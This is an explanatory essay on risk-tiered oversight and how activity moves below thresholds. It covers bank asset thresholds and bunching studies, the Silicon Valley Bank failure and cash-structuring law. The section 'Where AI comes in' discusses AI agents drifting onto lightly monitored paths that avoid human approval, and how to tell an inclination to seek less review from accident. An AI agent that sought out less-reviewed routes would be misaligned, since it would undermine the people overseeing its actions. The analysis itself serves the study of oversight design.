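# Risk-tiered oversight and how activity moves to the less closely watched tiers

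## What tiered oversight is and why its boundaries attract activity

Risk-tiered oversight means sorting activities by how much harm they could do and watching the more dangerous ones more closely. Bank supervisors and export-control agencies work this way, and the European Union adopted the same approach in its 2024 law on artificial intelligence. A tier is a set of activities that get the same level of oversight. Activities in the lowest tier may be approved automatically and those in the highest may be banned, while those in between may require notification or a human decision. The boundary is the test for which tier an activity falls in, and a numerical boundary is called a threshold.

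One argument for tiered oversight is that reviewers are scarce. Labonte and Perkins (2021), in *Over the Line*, a report for the US Congress, counted just over 5,000 American banks at the end of 2020. The median bank held about $300 million in assets and the largest held more than $3 trillion, ten thousand times as much. If examiners gave every bank the same attention, they would spend nearly all their hours on banks whose individual failure poses little or no risk to the financial system. Uniform rules also burden small banks more in proportion to their size. A rule that forces a bank with 20 employees to hire an accountant is a heavy burden for that bank, but has little effect on one that already has whole departments of accountants. And when few banks in a group engage in an activity, a rule about that activity probably costs the group more than it saves.

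But light oversight has drawbacks too. Labonte and Perkins note that 438 of the 507 US banks that failed between 2008 and 2014 had less than $1 billion in assets. These failures show that a lower tier is not harmless, though they don't show that small banks are riskier, since most banks are small.

Overseers can seldom measure risk directly, so they measure a proxy for it, such as a bank's assets, a chip's speed, or the amount of computing used to train an AI model. In *Adjusting and Indexing Certain Regulatory Thresholds*, a rule in force since January 2026, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures US bank deposits, describes total assets as a long-standing proxy for an institution's size. The rule adds that the FDIC sometimes combines assets with other measures as a proxy for risk or complexity.

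Labonte and Perkins point out that a single asset threshold leaves no doubt about which banks a rule covers, and that it may give banks fewer ways to avoid the rule than a test with many criteria, each of which a bank could restructure itself to meet. But assets are a proxy that only correlates with the risks that worry supervisors. If the aim is to spare banks that just take deposits and make loans, the share of loans and deposits on the balance sheet would measure that more directly. When a proxy doesn't match the risk exactly, a firm can change the proxy without changing the risk. Lawyers call this regulatory arbitrage, which Partnoy (2019), in *The Law of Two Prices*, describes as targeting the gap between a transaction's economic substance and its legal or regulatory treatment.

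### What a threshold does to a growing bank

A hypothetical bank earns 1% a year on its assets. Once those assets exceed $10 billion, it must follow a package of rules that costs a flat $20 million a year, however large it grows. At exactly $10 billion, the bank makes $100 million a year. At $11 billion, it makes $110 million but keeps only $90 million after the cost of the rules, so growing has left it $10 million a year worse off. It has to grow past $12 billion before it keeps more than it did at $10 billion.

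To earn as much as it did just below the threshold, a bank must grow past it by the fixed cost divided by its rate of return, or $20 million ÷ 0.01 = $2 billion. The required growth is larger if the fixed cost is higher and smaller if the bank is more profitable.

Now suppose the charge rises gradually with assets. The bank pays half a cent a year on each dollar of assets above $10 billion, up to the same $20 million maximum, which it reaches at $14 billion.

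| Assets | Kept each year, flat $20 million charge | Kept each year, gradual charge |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| $11 billion | $90 million | $105 million |
| $12 billion | $100 million | $110 million |
| $13 billion | $110 million | $115 million |
| $14 billion | $120 million | $120 million |
| $15 billion | $130 million | $130 million |

Under the gradual charge, growing never leaves the bank worse off, although between $10 billion and $14 billion the bank keeps only half of what each new dollar earns. The charge still discourages some growth, since a bank whose next loans would return 0.4% instead of 1% would stop at $10 billion. The charge also has to be phased in over a wide enough range. If the same $20 million were phased in over the first billion dollars above the line, the bank would pay two cents on each new dollar to earn one, so it would again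 lose money by growing through that range.

The flat charge is a notch, a boundary where the whole burden applies at once, so crossing it by a little costs a lot. Economists call the gradual charge a kink, because the rate at which the charge rises changes at the boundary but the charge itself doesn't jump. Slemrod (2013) gives an example of a notch in *Buenas notches*, a survey of notches in tax systems. A married American couple with an income of $30,000 could claim a tax credit of 50% on up to $2,000 of retirement saving. At $30,001 the credit fell to 20%, so one more dollar of income could cost them $600.

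Both shapes produce bunching, an excess of firms, products or transactions just below the threshold. What sets a notch apart, on Slemrod's account, is the hole above it. There is a range that nobody who understood the schedule and could adjust freely would choose, because stopping at the line leaves them better off. In the invented example that range runs from $10 billion to $12 billion. (Labonte and Perkins see some sign of bunching among real US banks.)

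The range just above a notch is rarely empty in practice, even though people there would be better off below it. Slemrod reports that Kleven and Waseem found clear bunching below the notches in Pakistani income-tax returns, but also many people in that range. The self-employed responded to the notches, while most wage earners apparently could not adjust their pay precisely enough. Bunching below a threshold is therefore decent evidence that people are reacting to it, but a lack of bunching is much weaker evidence that they don't want to, since they may just find it too hard to adjust.

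Rule-makers can have good reasons to write notches despite the trouble they cause. One is that many requirements are all-or-nothing. A firm either files a given report or does not, and the same is true of obtaining a licence or a human sign-off. Slemrod finds it hard to imagine a smooth gradation between a full value-added tax and the simplified version that many countries offer to small firms. The other reason is administrative. No authority can set a separate rate for every product, and Gillitzer, Kleven and Slemrod (2017) show in *A characteristics approach to optimal taxation* that when the number of rates is limited, notches are generally part of the best available system.

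### Four ways of moving down a tier

The simplest response to a threshold is to stay small, but that means giving up some activity. Firms and people have found four kinds of workaround that let them keep most of the activity and still qualify for the lower tier.

Splitting divides one activity into parts that each fall in a lower tier. In one zone of Jerusalem in 2010, property tax was 40.68 shekels per square metre on flats of up to 120 square metres and 54.70 on larger ones. Slemrod repeats an anecdote that some people bought two adjoining flats, each under the limit, and knocked down the wall between them.

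Redesign means changing a product so that its proxy value falls below the boundary while it keeps most of its capability. Gillitzer and colleagues recount that American arrow makers faced an excise tax on shafts 18 inches or longer, so they made arrows 17.9 inches long.

Relabelling means describing an activity so that it is placed in a lower tier, as when a company calls a worker an independent contractor instead of an employee. US tax law distinguishes the two with a twenty-factor test, and Slemrod says many of the factors are hard or impossible to measure.

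Relocation means moving an activity to a place, entity or channel with less oversight. Massachusetts, for example, taxes alcohol more heavily than New Hampshire, and some Massachusetts residents drive across the border to buy it.

The four differ in how much work they take. An arrow maker has to retool, whereas a company that relabels a worker needs only a new contract. Slemrod has proposed that taxpayers most readily change the timing of transactions, then how they account for them, and least readily how much they really work or save. He concedes that nobody has explained this pattern satisfactorily. If it carries over to other kinds of oversight, changes on paper should appear before changes in products, and a regulator who looks only for redesigned goods will notice the response too late.

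Redesign can also leave everyone with worse goods. When Indonesia taxed motorcycles more lightly than cars, makers brought out a three-wheeled motorcycle with benches for up to eight passengers. It suited buyers only because it was taxed as a motorcycle.

### Boundaries that weaken without anyone gaming them

A boundary can also fail while everyone on both sides of it behaves as before, because the link between proxy and risk changes. This weakening is called drift. For example, in 1993 the FDIC required annual audits and reports on internal controls from banks with $500 million or more in assets, which covered about 1,000 of some 14,000 institutions. By 2005, the same threshold covered more than 1,150 of 8,900. The upper tier's share of banks had risen from roughly 7% to 13%, which the FDIC attributes to inflation and to mergers across the industry.

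Here drift made the upper tier too wide. It can also make the tier too narrow, if a given amount of the proxy comes to carry more risk than it did when the rule was written. In either case the remedy is to adjust the threshold, which has little to do with catching anyone. The FDIC's new rule, for example, raises a set of old thresholds and indexes most of them to consumer prices. Indexing would not address deliberate evasion, as in the case of the two flats with a missing wall.

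The two failures are easy to confuse because both look at first like risky activity in the wrong tier. Bunching helps tell them apart. People who are working around a threshold gather just beneath it, while inflation pushes the whole population past the threshold without leaving a cluster below it.

### Avoidance and evasion

Much of the activity at boundaries is lawful. Avoidance is the lawful use of a boundary to escape a burden, as when a bank turns away deposits to stay at $9.9 billion. Evasion is being on the wrong side of the boundary and hiding or denying it, as when a bank holds $10.5 billion and reports $9.9 billion.

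The classic American statement on legal lines and evasion is in the syllabus of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bullen v. Wisconsin* (1916). A case on the safe side of a statutory line is "none the worse legally" even if someone has used everything the law permits. To condemn an act as evasion, a court must find it on the wrong side of the line, and both the law's wording and the policy behind it help determine where the line is. The facts show how much the policy can matter. A donor had given stocks and bonds to a trustee in another state but kept the income for life and control over who would eventually get the money. Wisconsin taxed the whole fund as an inheritance, and the Court let the tax stand because the donor had given up the property only on paper.

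A good deal of conduct between the clear cases is lawful but unwelcome. HMRC, the UK tax authority, defines avoidance in *Measuring tax gaps 2025 edition* (2025) as bending the rules to gain an advantage "that Parliament never intended", often through artificial transactions, and estimates the revenue lost that way. Partnoy goes further in the abstract of his article in the Georgetown Law Journal's *Volume 107*, urging scholars to stop describing regulatory arbitrage as "perfectly legal" and to ask, among other things, whether the people doing it reasonably believed that their transactions deserved the lighter treatment. That test is fairer than a bright line to people who make honest mistakes, but it is far harder to apply because it depends on what somebody believed.

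Whether a bank evades a rule or legally avoids it makes very little difference to the risk its depositors face, but it does affect the remedy. Evasion calls for inspectors and penalties, while the usual remedy for avoidance is to redraw the boundary.

### Where AI comes in

AI meets tiered oversight in three separate ways, and evidence about one of them tells us little about the others.

Governments now sort AI into risk tiers, and the companies that build or sell it have the same reasons as any bank to prefer a lower one. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025), a white paper from the National University of Tucumán in Argentina, argues that risk-based AI regulation overlooks this because it treats the companies it governs as "largely passive recipients of rules". Paz expects companies to adapt by reducing their formal exposure more than their actual impact, shifting functions across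 organisational or national borders, pushing risk on to their customers, and replacing regulated practices with less visible ones. He regards this as normal behaviour for competing firms that does not require bad intent.

Paz's main illustration is an invented scenario in which a regulator classes AI systems for hiring and lending as high-risk. Firms respond by spreading each decision over several components, such as a pre-filter, a recommendation system and a human review step, none of which crosses the threshold alone. Auditors check each component and find nothing wrong, because the discrimination arises from how the components work together. This is a believable example of splitting. Paz says the pattern recurs in practice but documents no instance of it, so the scenario is not evidence of how often companies do this or how much harm follows.

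The criticism about passivity is also too broad for tiered regulation in general, since Labonte and Perkins list regulatory arbitrage among the known drawbacks of tailoring bank rules. Paz also argues that finer categories and better metrics cannot rescue the risk-based approach. The example of the invented bank at least partly contradicts this, because replacing a flat charge with a gradual one removes the losing stretch altogether. His paper is best read as a prediction about AI rules that can be tested against how companies actually behave.

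AI may also help people game legal tiers unrelated to AI. Finding a gap in a tax code has always taken expensive expertise. In an abstract reproduced in TaxProf Blog's *Fleischer* (2010), Victor Fleischer writes that many people sense, correctly, that the rich and well-advised escape burdens everyone else bears. If a language model can do the adviser's searching, the cost that kept other people using the rules as intended may fall, though the person still decides whether to use the gap.

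The last possibility concerns AI agents, which are AI systems that take many actions with tools in pursuit of a goal, without a person approving each one. Developers or users may also sort an agent's actions into tiers, letting some through automatically and holding others for human approval. The boundary between these tiers works much like a notch, because an action that crosses it even slightly has to wait just as long for approval as one that crosses it by a lot. Agents might therefore end up on a lightly monitored path, a route to a result that passes only through tiers or channels with little review.

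If an agent takes a path with less review, there are three different explanations. Ability means that the agent can find such a path, for instance when a tester asks it to look for one. Inclination means that it tends to choose the path because there is less review there, even when a well-monitored route would serve the task equally well. Accident means that it took the path for an unrelated reason, such as the path being shorter or the usual route being blocked.

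People often confuse an agent's ability to find gaps in oversight with an inclination to seek them out. Evidence that an agent can find gaps on request does not show that it will look for them at work. An agent with no such inclination can still do unseen damage if the quickest way to finish its task happens to have no reviewer. Closing that route prevents this, but an agent that prefers to go unobserved may look for another. To tell inclination from accident, an experimenter has to vary the monitoring on a route while keeping its length and difficulty the same. If the agent's choices do not change, the monitoring was not driving them.

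## US bank rules that start at an asset size

American bank regulation offers some of the best evidence on how firms behave near a threshold. Congress moved the main thresholds twice in eight years, and banks report their total assets every quarter, so economists can compare banks of the same size with and without a given rule. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 set major thresholds at $10 billion and $50 billion. A 2018 law removed most of the requirements that began at $50 billion.

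### From two thresholds to four categories

Under the Dodd-Frank Act, a bank that grew past $10 billion in assets got a new regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, whose manual for examiners runs to 924 pages. The bank also had to run a yearly stress test, forecasting its losses and capital in a bad economy, and publish the results. For each debit card payment, the bank could charge the merchant no more than 21 cents plus 0.05% of the purchase, about half the earlier average fee. Donald Morgan and Bryan Yang list these changes in *Fear of $10 Billion* (2016), a post on Liberty Street Economics, the research blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.

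Once a bank reached $50 billion in assets, the Federal Reserve (the US central bank, which also supervises large banks) added capital and liquidity requirements, stress tests and a "living will", a plan for winding the bank down if it failed. Stricter versions of some rules began at $250 billion.

The 2018 law raised the $50 billion threshold to $250 billion but let the Fed apply tougher standards from $100 billion. The Fed did so in its 2019 "tailoring" rules, which sort large banks into four categories. *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks*, a Cleveland Fed commentary (Siedlarek and Wang, 2026), sets out the main differences.

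| Category | Total assets | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| IV | $100 billion to $250 billion | Fed stress test every two years; liquidity requirements |
| III | $250 billion to $700 billion | Fed stress test every year; the bank's own stress test every two years; extra leverage and capital rules |
| II | $700 billion or more | The bank's own stress test every year; stricter liquidity rules; unrealized losses on some securities count against capital |
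| I | Banks whose failure could threaten the global system | A capital surcharge and further loss-absorbing requirements |

Foreign activity or heavy short-term borrowing can also put a bank in a higher category, but asset size determines the category for most banks. The $10 billion threshold stayed in place, with some changes to the requirements it triggers.

### Bunching under the Dodd-Frank thresholds

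In 2016, the evidence that banks were avoiding the $10 billion threshold was mostly anecdotal. Morgan and Yang examined every quarterly asset figure between $9 billion and $11 billion for roughly five years on each side of the Dodd-Frank Act. The share of figures under $10 billion rose from 48% before the act to 77% after it. They found no similar shift between $7 billion and $9 billion or between $11 billion and $13 billion.

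Banks also crossed the threshold less often after the act. Banks just under it spent the next four quarters above it in 25 of 167 cases (15%) before the act and 16 of 217 (7%) afterwards. A bank that stays at $9.6 billion for three years appears in these data twelve times, so there are far fewer independent decisions than cases. But the shift is large, and it appears only where the rules changed.

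Morgan and Yang could find no systematic evidence either way at the $50 billion and $250 billion thresholds, because only a handful of banks were near them.

In *Effects of fixed nominal thresholds for enhanced supervision*, Hou and Warusawitharana (2018) counted the banks within 20% of each threshold. They compared twelve-quarter averages from 2003–2006 and 2015–2017.

| Average number of banks | 2003–2006 | 2015–2017 |
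|---|---|---|
| $8 billion to $10 billion | 10.5 | 22.6 |
| $10 billion to $12 billion | 8.8 | 8.1 |
| Average ratio, below to above | 1.2 | 3.3 |
| $40 billion to $50 billion | 6.5 | 3.4 |
| $50 billion to $60 billion | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| Average ratio, below to above | 1.6 | 2.4 |

The number of banks just under $10 billion more than doubled, while the number just over it barely changed. At $25 billion, where no major rule began, the ratio of banks just below to banks just above was 1.4 in both periods. The $50 billion result is much less reliable. The ratio rose even though the number of banks just below the threshold fell by almost half, and one bank crossing the threshold in either direction would change the ratio a lot.

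Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018), in *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds*, found that banks just under the thresholds grew their assets and loans more slowly and charged higher rates on commercial loans. This is consistent with banks rationing the growth they have left before the threshold and making only the loans that earn the most.

However, Hou and Warusawitharana cite a study by Kay, Manuszak and Vojtech, which found that banks subject to the debit-fee cap had not strategically avoided the $10 billion threshold and had passed the lost income on to customers through higher fees on deposit products. This finding and the evidence of avoidance could both be right if the stress tests and the new regulator did more than the fee cap to keep other banks below the threshold.

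### Working out the cost from the bunching

Regulators are supposed to weigh a rule's costs against its benefits, but they often have to ask banks for the cost, and banks that want lighter rules have a reason to overstate it. In *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2022) instead inferred the cost from what banks give up to avoid the rules.

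In the model, a bank pays more for funding as it grows, so its profit margin shrinks and its total profit peaks at one size. A bank loses little profit by shrinking to a threshold if its preferred size is just above it, but does better to grow and comply if its preferred size is far above. A marginal bank in between is indifferent because the profit it would lose by shrinking equals the cost of the rules.

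Let A be the marginal bank's preferred size, T the threshold, and Δ the natural logarithm of A ÷ T. The cost of the rules, as a share of the bank's profit, is then

cost = 1 − (1 + Δ) × e^(−Δ)

The lending rate and the funding rate cancel out, so the authors can estimate the cost from bank sizes alone. They used about 40,000 quarterly observations from 2001 to 2019 and assumed that, without the rules, bank sizes would follow a smooth power law, with many small banks and steadily fewer large ones.

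The estimated cost of crossing $10 billion is 0.41% of annual profits, and the extra cost of crossing $50 billion is 0.11%. With those estimates, the formula gives marginal banks of about $11 billion and $52.4 billion. So a bank that would prefer to hold $11 billion gives up about 9% of its assets to save 0.41% of its profit. It loses little profit by shrinking because, near its preferred size, the last billion of assets adds almost nothing to profit. A fairly small cost can therefore produce bunching that is easy to see on a graph.

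For a bank with $50 billion in assets and profits of 1.6% of assets, the two costs total $4.16 million a year, or the salaries of about 52 compliance officers. Roughly $3.3 million of that comes from the rules that begin at $10 billion. *Regulatory Tripwires* (Zywicki 2026), a critique of thresholds, attributes the whole $4.16 million to the $50 billion threshold, which overstates that threshold's cost more than fourfold. Zywicki also says the estimate leaves out income lost to the debit-fee cap, but the method should capture that loss, because a bank deciding whether to cross would count lost fees along with its other costs.

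Alvero and colleagues found that banks' own estimates of what the rules cost are usually much larger than theirs. Some of the gap may be exaggeration, and some may come from the method, in which a lack of bunching below the threshold implies a low cost. A bank that can't control its deposits precisely, or that expects to outgrow the threshold within a year, may not bother to stay below it even if the rules are expensive. The researchers tried to allow for this by adding random error to bank sizes and dropping the first years after the act, which barely changed the result. I would still treat their figures as closer to a lower bound than to a midpoint.

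### What happened when the $50 billion threshold went away

If the rules cause the bunching, it should disappear once the rules are removed. Siedlarek and Wang tested this with data from 2016 to 2023. Before the tailoring rules, about three quarters of the observations between $40 billion and $60 billion were below $50 billion. Afterwards, that share fell, and banks grew past $50 billion about twice as often.

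The bunching reappeared at the new thresholds. Before the change, banks with between $80 billion and $120 billion in assets were spread fairly evenly, but afterwards a cluster formed at around $90 billion. Bunching below $250 billion also increased, but by less. This makes sense because a bank crossing $100 billion faces kinds of regulation it hasn't faced before, while one crossing $250 billion mostly faces tighter versions of rules it already follows.

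These results come from few banks. Five crossed $100 billion after the change, up from four before it, and four crossed $250 billion, up from two. The pandemic also brought banks many new deposits, and inflation then raised the dollar value of their assets. Siedlarek and Wang compare graphs and report no statistical test, so their results are only suggestive, especially the one for $250 billion. The crossings still show that the thresholds slow some banks without stopping growth altogether.

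The early and later studies disagree less than they seem to. Morgan and Yang, Hou and Warusawitharana, and Alvero and colleagues all found bunching at $10 billion under the Dodd-Frank Act, although Kay, Manuszak and Vojtech found no strategic avoidance there among banks subject to the debit-fee cap. At $50 billion, Morgan and Yang had too few banks to draw a conclusion, while later researchers had more years of data and used wider size ranges or modeled the whole distribution. The finding of less bunching at $50 billion after 2019 reflects a change in the rule. No study in 2016 could have found a response to the $100 billion threshold, because it didn't exist yet.

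### A $250 million threshold and its cost to borrowers

A much older threshold gives a cleaner test because it affected small banks, and there are many of them. The Community Reinvestment Act of 1977 encourages banks to lend to low- and moderate-income people in the areas they serve. In 1995 regulators revised the rules under it so that banks with more than $250 million in assets faced a broader evaluation every two years and smaller banks a simpler one every five. A poor record can count against a bank that wants to open a branch or buy a competitor.

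*Strategically Staying Small*, by Jacelly Cespedes, Jordan Nickerson and Carlos Parra on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, reports that banks bunched just below $250 million in assets from 1996 to 2004. They had not done so from 1986 to 1993, before the reform. They also did not bunch at $150 million or $350 million, where no rule under the act began, so a general preference for round numbers would not explain the pattern.

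The authors then compared banks that had held $200 million to $250 million in 1994 with other banks of similar size. After the reform, the banks near the threshold grew 4.4 percentage points more slowly, a gap that first appeared in 1995. They also had a rejection rate 1.3 to 2.2 percentage points higher for loan applications that would have earned credit under the act. A rule meant to increase lending to poorer borrowers therefore led some banks to lend them less.

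The effects seem to have spread to local businesses. In counties served by the bunching banks, firms with fewer than 20 employees became a smaller share of all businesses, and patents assigned to individuals fell by 4.9% to 7.1%. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on the banks themselves, because many other things affect a county's businesses and inventors.

Alvero and colleagues estimate that the Dodd-Frank thresholds have a small public cost, equal to a 0.02% tax on the output of firms that depend on bank loans. Congress presumably did not want banks above $50 billion in assets to gain market share, but they did in their simulation because medium-sized banks held back their growth and fewer new banks opened.

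A count of banks can miss some forms of avoidance. In a paper from a research centre that takes money from companies with interests in the subject, Zywicki argues that the debit-fee cap encouraged financial-technology companies and banks to form partnerships largely to avoid the $10 billion threshold. That would be relocation, since the card business moves to a bank with lighter rules. Some banks also stay below a threshold until they can merge into a bank well above it, which spreads the cost of compliance over more assets.

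Slower growth may be partly a benefit because, as Morgan and Yang point out, very large banks can endanger the whole financial system. This is a reasonable defence of a threshold at $250 billion, but it does little to justify one at $10 billion and nothing to justify one at $250 million.

### Did the lighter tier matter at Silicon Valley Bank?

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, when its parent company had about $212 billion in assets. Its customers were mostly technology and life-science companies, and it had put much of their money into long-term securities, which lost value as interest rates rose. On 8 March it announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling securities and planned to raise capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more on 10 March.

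Silicon Valley Bank grew quickly, and it stayed in a lower supervisory tier for longer because the Federal Reserve raised the threshold, not because the bank limited its growth. According to the Fed's April 2023 review, the threshold for large-bank supervision rose from $50 billion to $100 billion in July 2018, which delayed closer supervision of the bank by at least three years. Scheduled supervision hours fell by more than 40% between 2017 and 2020, partly because of the pandemic. About eight people supervised the bank in the lower tier, and about 20 did after it moved up in 2021. Even then, the new rules had long transition periods, and the bank's first Fed stress test was not due until 2024.

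The review also compared the bank's position with the requirements that would have applied without the 2018 law and the tailoring rules. The bank would have needed about $8 billion more in easily sold assets in December 2022 and about $14 billion more in February 2023. Its reported capital would have been $1.9 billion lower, because it would have had to count unrealized losses on some of its securities. It would have passed one test of stable funding and one of leverage.

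These numbers are weaker evidence against the 2018 law than they appear. The liquidity and capital rules in question would have applied because the bank had more than $10 billion in foreign exposure, a separate threshold that it crossed in 2020, not because it had passed $50 billion in assets. The review acknowledges that the bank might have managed its size and foreign exposure to stay out of the stricter tier, and the bunching studies make that a serious possibility.

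An extra $14 billion would not have covered a run that took $40 billion in a day. It might have made the run less likely, or a visible shortfall might have forced the bank to act months earlier. According to the review, as quoted in regreport.info's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023), tougher requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure" but would probably have made the bank more resilient.

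The opposing view is that managers and examiners failed at their existing duties. The bank had broken its own limits on interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022 it responded to a breach by changing its assumptions about how long deposits would stay, which lowered the measured risk but not the actual risk. The Congressional Research Service (2023) notes that risk management was the one enhanced Dodd-Frank requirement that still applied from $50 billion in assets, yet the bank reportedly had no permanent chief risk officer from April 2022 to January 2023.

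Supervisors were slow to act even after the bank entered the higher tier. From July 2022 the bank repeatedly failed its own liquidity stress tests, but supervisors treated the shortfall as an operational matter. They spent more than seven months preparing an enforcement agreement, and the bank failed before they delivered it.

The law firm Davis Polk disputes the Fed's review, relying mainly on a later report by the Fed's inspector general. The inspector general criticized the examiners more than the review did, and blamed the 2018 law for weaker supervision only while the bank had between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets. Davis Polk argues that the inspector general was more independent and had more time, whereas in the earlier review supervisors were essentially assessing themselves. The firm concludes that tougher rules for all banks above $100 billion would be a mistake.

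But the period that the inspector general singles out matters most here. The bank passed $50 billion in assets around the start of 2018 and, on the average the Fed uses, $100 billion in June 2021. Both reports therefore accept that the lighter tier weakened supervision during years of rapid growth. It is much less certain that earlier scrutiny would have saved the bank, because examiners acted slowly in 2022. The Fed's review acknowledges that the causes of a single failure are hard to separate.

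The bank's size was also a poor measure of its risk. About 94% of its deposits were uninsured, and many belonged to companies that shared the same investors and could panic together. Examiners in the lower tier commonly looked at the ratio of "core" deposits to assets. That ratio counted the large uninsured accounts as core, so the bank's funding looked stable.

### Higher thresholds in 2025 and 2026

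Regulators and Congress have since been raising thresholds again. A November 2025 FDIC rule raised the asset size at which banks need independent audits from $500 million to $1 billion, as regreport.info's *FDIC bumps independent audit reporting threshold to $1 billion; more* (2025) reports. In September 2026, following a new housing law, regulators let certain banks with up to $6 billion in assets, rather than $3 billion, go 18 months between on-site examinations instead of 12, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies reduce regulatory burden for community banks* (2026). The FDIC has also proposed requiring banks to file plans for their own failure starting at $100 billion in assets instead of $50 billion, according to the law firm Orrick (2026).

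The Fed may revise the four categories next. *Fed tailoring review could ease requirements for six banks* (Walker, 2026) lists American Express and Deutsche Bank's US business among the biggest beneficiaries of a proposed update. In October, Michelle Bowman, the Fed's head of supervision, announced plans to revise the thresholds so that banks could grow larger before tougher standards applied (Berry, 2026, *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*). On 1 December, the Fed was still considering whether to adjust its fixed-dollar thresholds every five years (EconoTimes, *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*).

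Adjusting the thresholds regularly would deal with drift but do little about bunching. When the $50 billion threshold went away, banks began to gather below $100 billion. They would probably gather below whatever number replaces it unless the burden of crossing also increases more gradually.

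## Cash reports at $10,000 and the offence of splitting deposits

A person can stay below a limit on cash deposits by making two deposits instead of one, which is much easier than turning business away to keep a bank below $10 billion in assets. American law has had to deal with deposit splitting since 1972, when the Treasury set $10,000 as the amount above which banks must report a cash transaction.

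The bank files a currency transaction report, which gives the name, address and taxpayer number of the person handling the cash. Casinos and money services businesses, such as money transmitters, file the same form. The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau, which keeps them in a database that investigators can search. Financial institutions filed about 167 million reports in fiscal years 2014 to 2023, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. Being named in a report does not imply wrongdoing, and the businesses that appear most often are grocery and convenience stores, restaurants and gas stations.

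The amount of cash serves as a proxy for the chance that it comes from crime. If the threshold applied to each transaction separately, depositors could very easily change the amount without changing where the money came from. Someone who split $30,000 of drug money into several deposits would end up with the same bank balance and lose only time.

### Three answers to splitting

In 1986 Congress made it a crime, known as structuring, to split a transaction in order to evade the reporting requirement, even if the money is lawful.

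The Treasury added an aggregation rule in 1987. A bank must report several cash transactions as one if it knows they are by or for the same person and the cash paid in or the cash taken out totals more than $10,000 in one business day. The rule covers all of the bank's branches and cash machines.

The third measure against splitting deposits is the suspicious activity report, which Congress authorized in 1992. Banks must file one when they suspect a crime, including when a customer seems to be splitting cash to stay under the threshold. Deposits made on different days fall outside the aggregation rule, but they can still lead to a suspicious activity report and a prosecution for structuring.

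Aggregation is the most mechanical of the three, since nobody has to judge the customer's intent. But it needs a shared identity and a time window, and both are hard to choose well. A one-day window is easy to apply but misses splitting spread over several days. A longer window would catch more splitting but also a lot of ordinary trade. A café that banks $2,000 in cash a day would pass $10,000 on the sixth day without making a large deposit.

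Identifying the person at the counter is harder still, because that person may be an employee or relative of the account holder and not a customer of the bank. The bank can't know in the morning whether they will be back in the afternoon. Some banks therefore record the identity of everyone who makes a cash transaction, and one large bank told GAO that it does so from $500. The aggregation rule has led banks to collect personal details for many transactions that never need a report.

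Combining too many transactions in one report also causes problems. One bank described reports that named more than 750 parties, and officials at two federal agencies said that large combined reports can join unrelated transactions and make the money harder to trace. Anyone adding up an AI agent's actions would likewise have to decide which actions belong together and over what period.

### What Ratzlaf had to know

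The structuring offence avoids both problems because it depends on the person's purpose. This makes it a substance test, a rule that classifies by purpose or effect instead of form. However, it is hard to prove the purpose and to decide how much the person must have known.

That question came up in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994). Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a Nevada casino $160,000 from blackjack and arrived with $100,000 in cash. When staff told him they would have to report the payment, he went to several banks and bought cashier's checks, each for less than $10,000. He admitted doing this to avoid the banks' reports. The government did not claim that the cash came from crime. A jury convicted him after the judge said it could do so even if he hadn't known that splitting was illegal.

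The Court reversed the conviction by five votes to four. The penalty applied only to people "willfully violating" the law, and Justice Ginsburg reasoned for the majority that the word "willfully" would add nothing if an intention to avoid the report were enough. She also thought that splitting cash was "not inevitably nefarious", since a person might make small deposits for fear that the bank's reports would attract burglars, or to keep a former spouse from learning of his wealth. She cited an 1873 case in which the Court had seen nothing illegal in paying a $20 debt with two $10 checks to escape a two-cent stamp duty. Splitting the checks was avoidance in the terms of *Bullen v. Wisconsin*, but with cash, Congress has forbidden the splitting itself.

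Justice Blackmun answered in dissent that anyone guilty of structuring already knows the law regulates large cash transactions, so they can hardly complain of surprise. He also feared that the ruling would make most prosecutions difficult or impossible. Ginsburg replied that juries could infer knowledge from a defendant's conduct, as they do in other cases.

Blackmun's point about surprise is weaker than it looks, because a bank or casino will often tell a customer about the reporting rule, as the casino told Ratzlaf, but has less reason to mention the separate crime of splitting. In 1988 the Treasury proposed requiring banks to tell customers about that crime, but it withdrew the proposal a year later.

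Congress adopted Blackmun's position within the year by dropping the "willfully" requirement for structuring. Prosecutors must now prove that a person split transactions, knew that banks had to report cash above $10,000, and meant to evade the reports. They no longer have to prove that the person knew splitting was a crime.

### Seizures of lawful money

The government can also take money involved in structuring without convicting anyone. Under civil forfeiture, investigators need probable cause to seize the money, and the government can keep it if the evidence makes a violation more likely than not. The fullest account of how this worked is *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), an audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which oversees the Internal Revenue Service (IRS).

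The auditors drew a random sample of 306 from the 431 IRS investigations in fiscal years 2012 to 2014 that led to civil seizures mainly for structuring. They dropped five that did not fit and could not tell where the money came from in another 23. In 252 of the remaining 278 cases, or 91%, they found no evidence that the money came from a crime or had been part of one, apart from the alleged structuring. IRS investigators had identified tax violations in 21 of those 252. In the other 231, the government seized and kept $17.1 million.

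Most of the owners were businesses that handled a lot of cash, such as shops, restaurants and gas stations. Investigators relied mainly on the pattern of transactions to justify a seizure and usually interviewed the owner afterwards. Owners gave a realistic defence or explanation in 54 investigations, and in 43 of those the auditors found no sign that the IRS had considered it. In 37 investigations the government appeared to have offered not to prosecute in exchange for settling the forfeiture. A judge decided only one of the 252 cases, and the owner won it because the government had filed too late.

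The 91% comes from a sample of seizures, so it does not show that nine in ten people who split deposits are honest. Some prosecutors encouraged "quick hit" cases that they could settle fast, which may have skewed the sample towards businesses with no other crime to investigate. The auditors also thought the pattern of transactions in many cases was compelling and might point to tax avoidance. Many of the owners may well have broken the structuring law as Congress wrote it.

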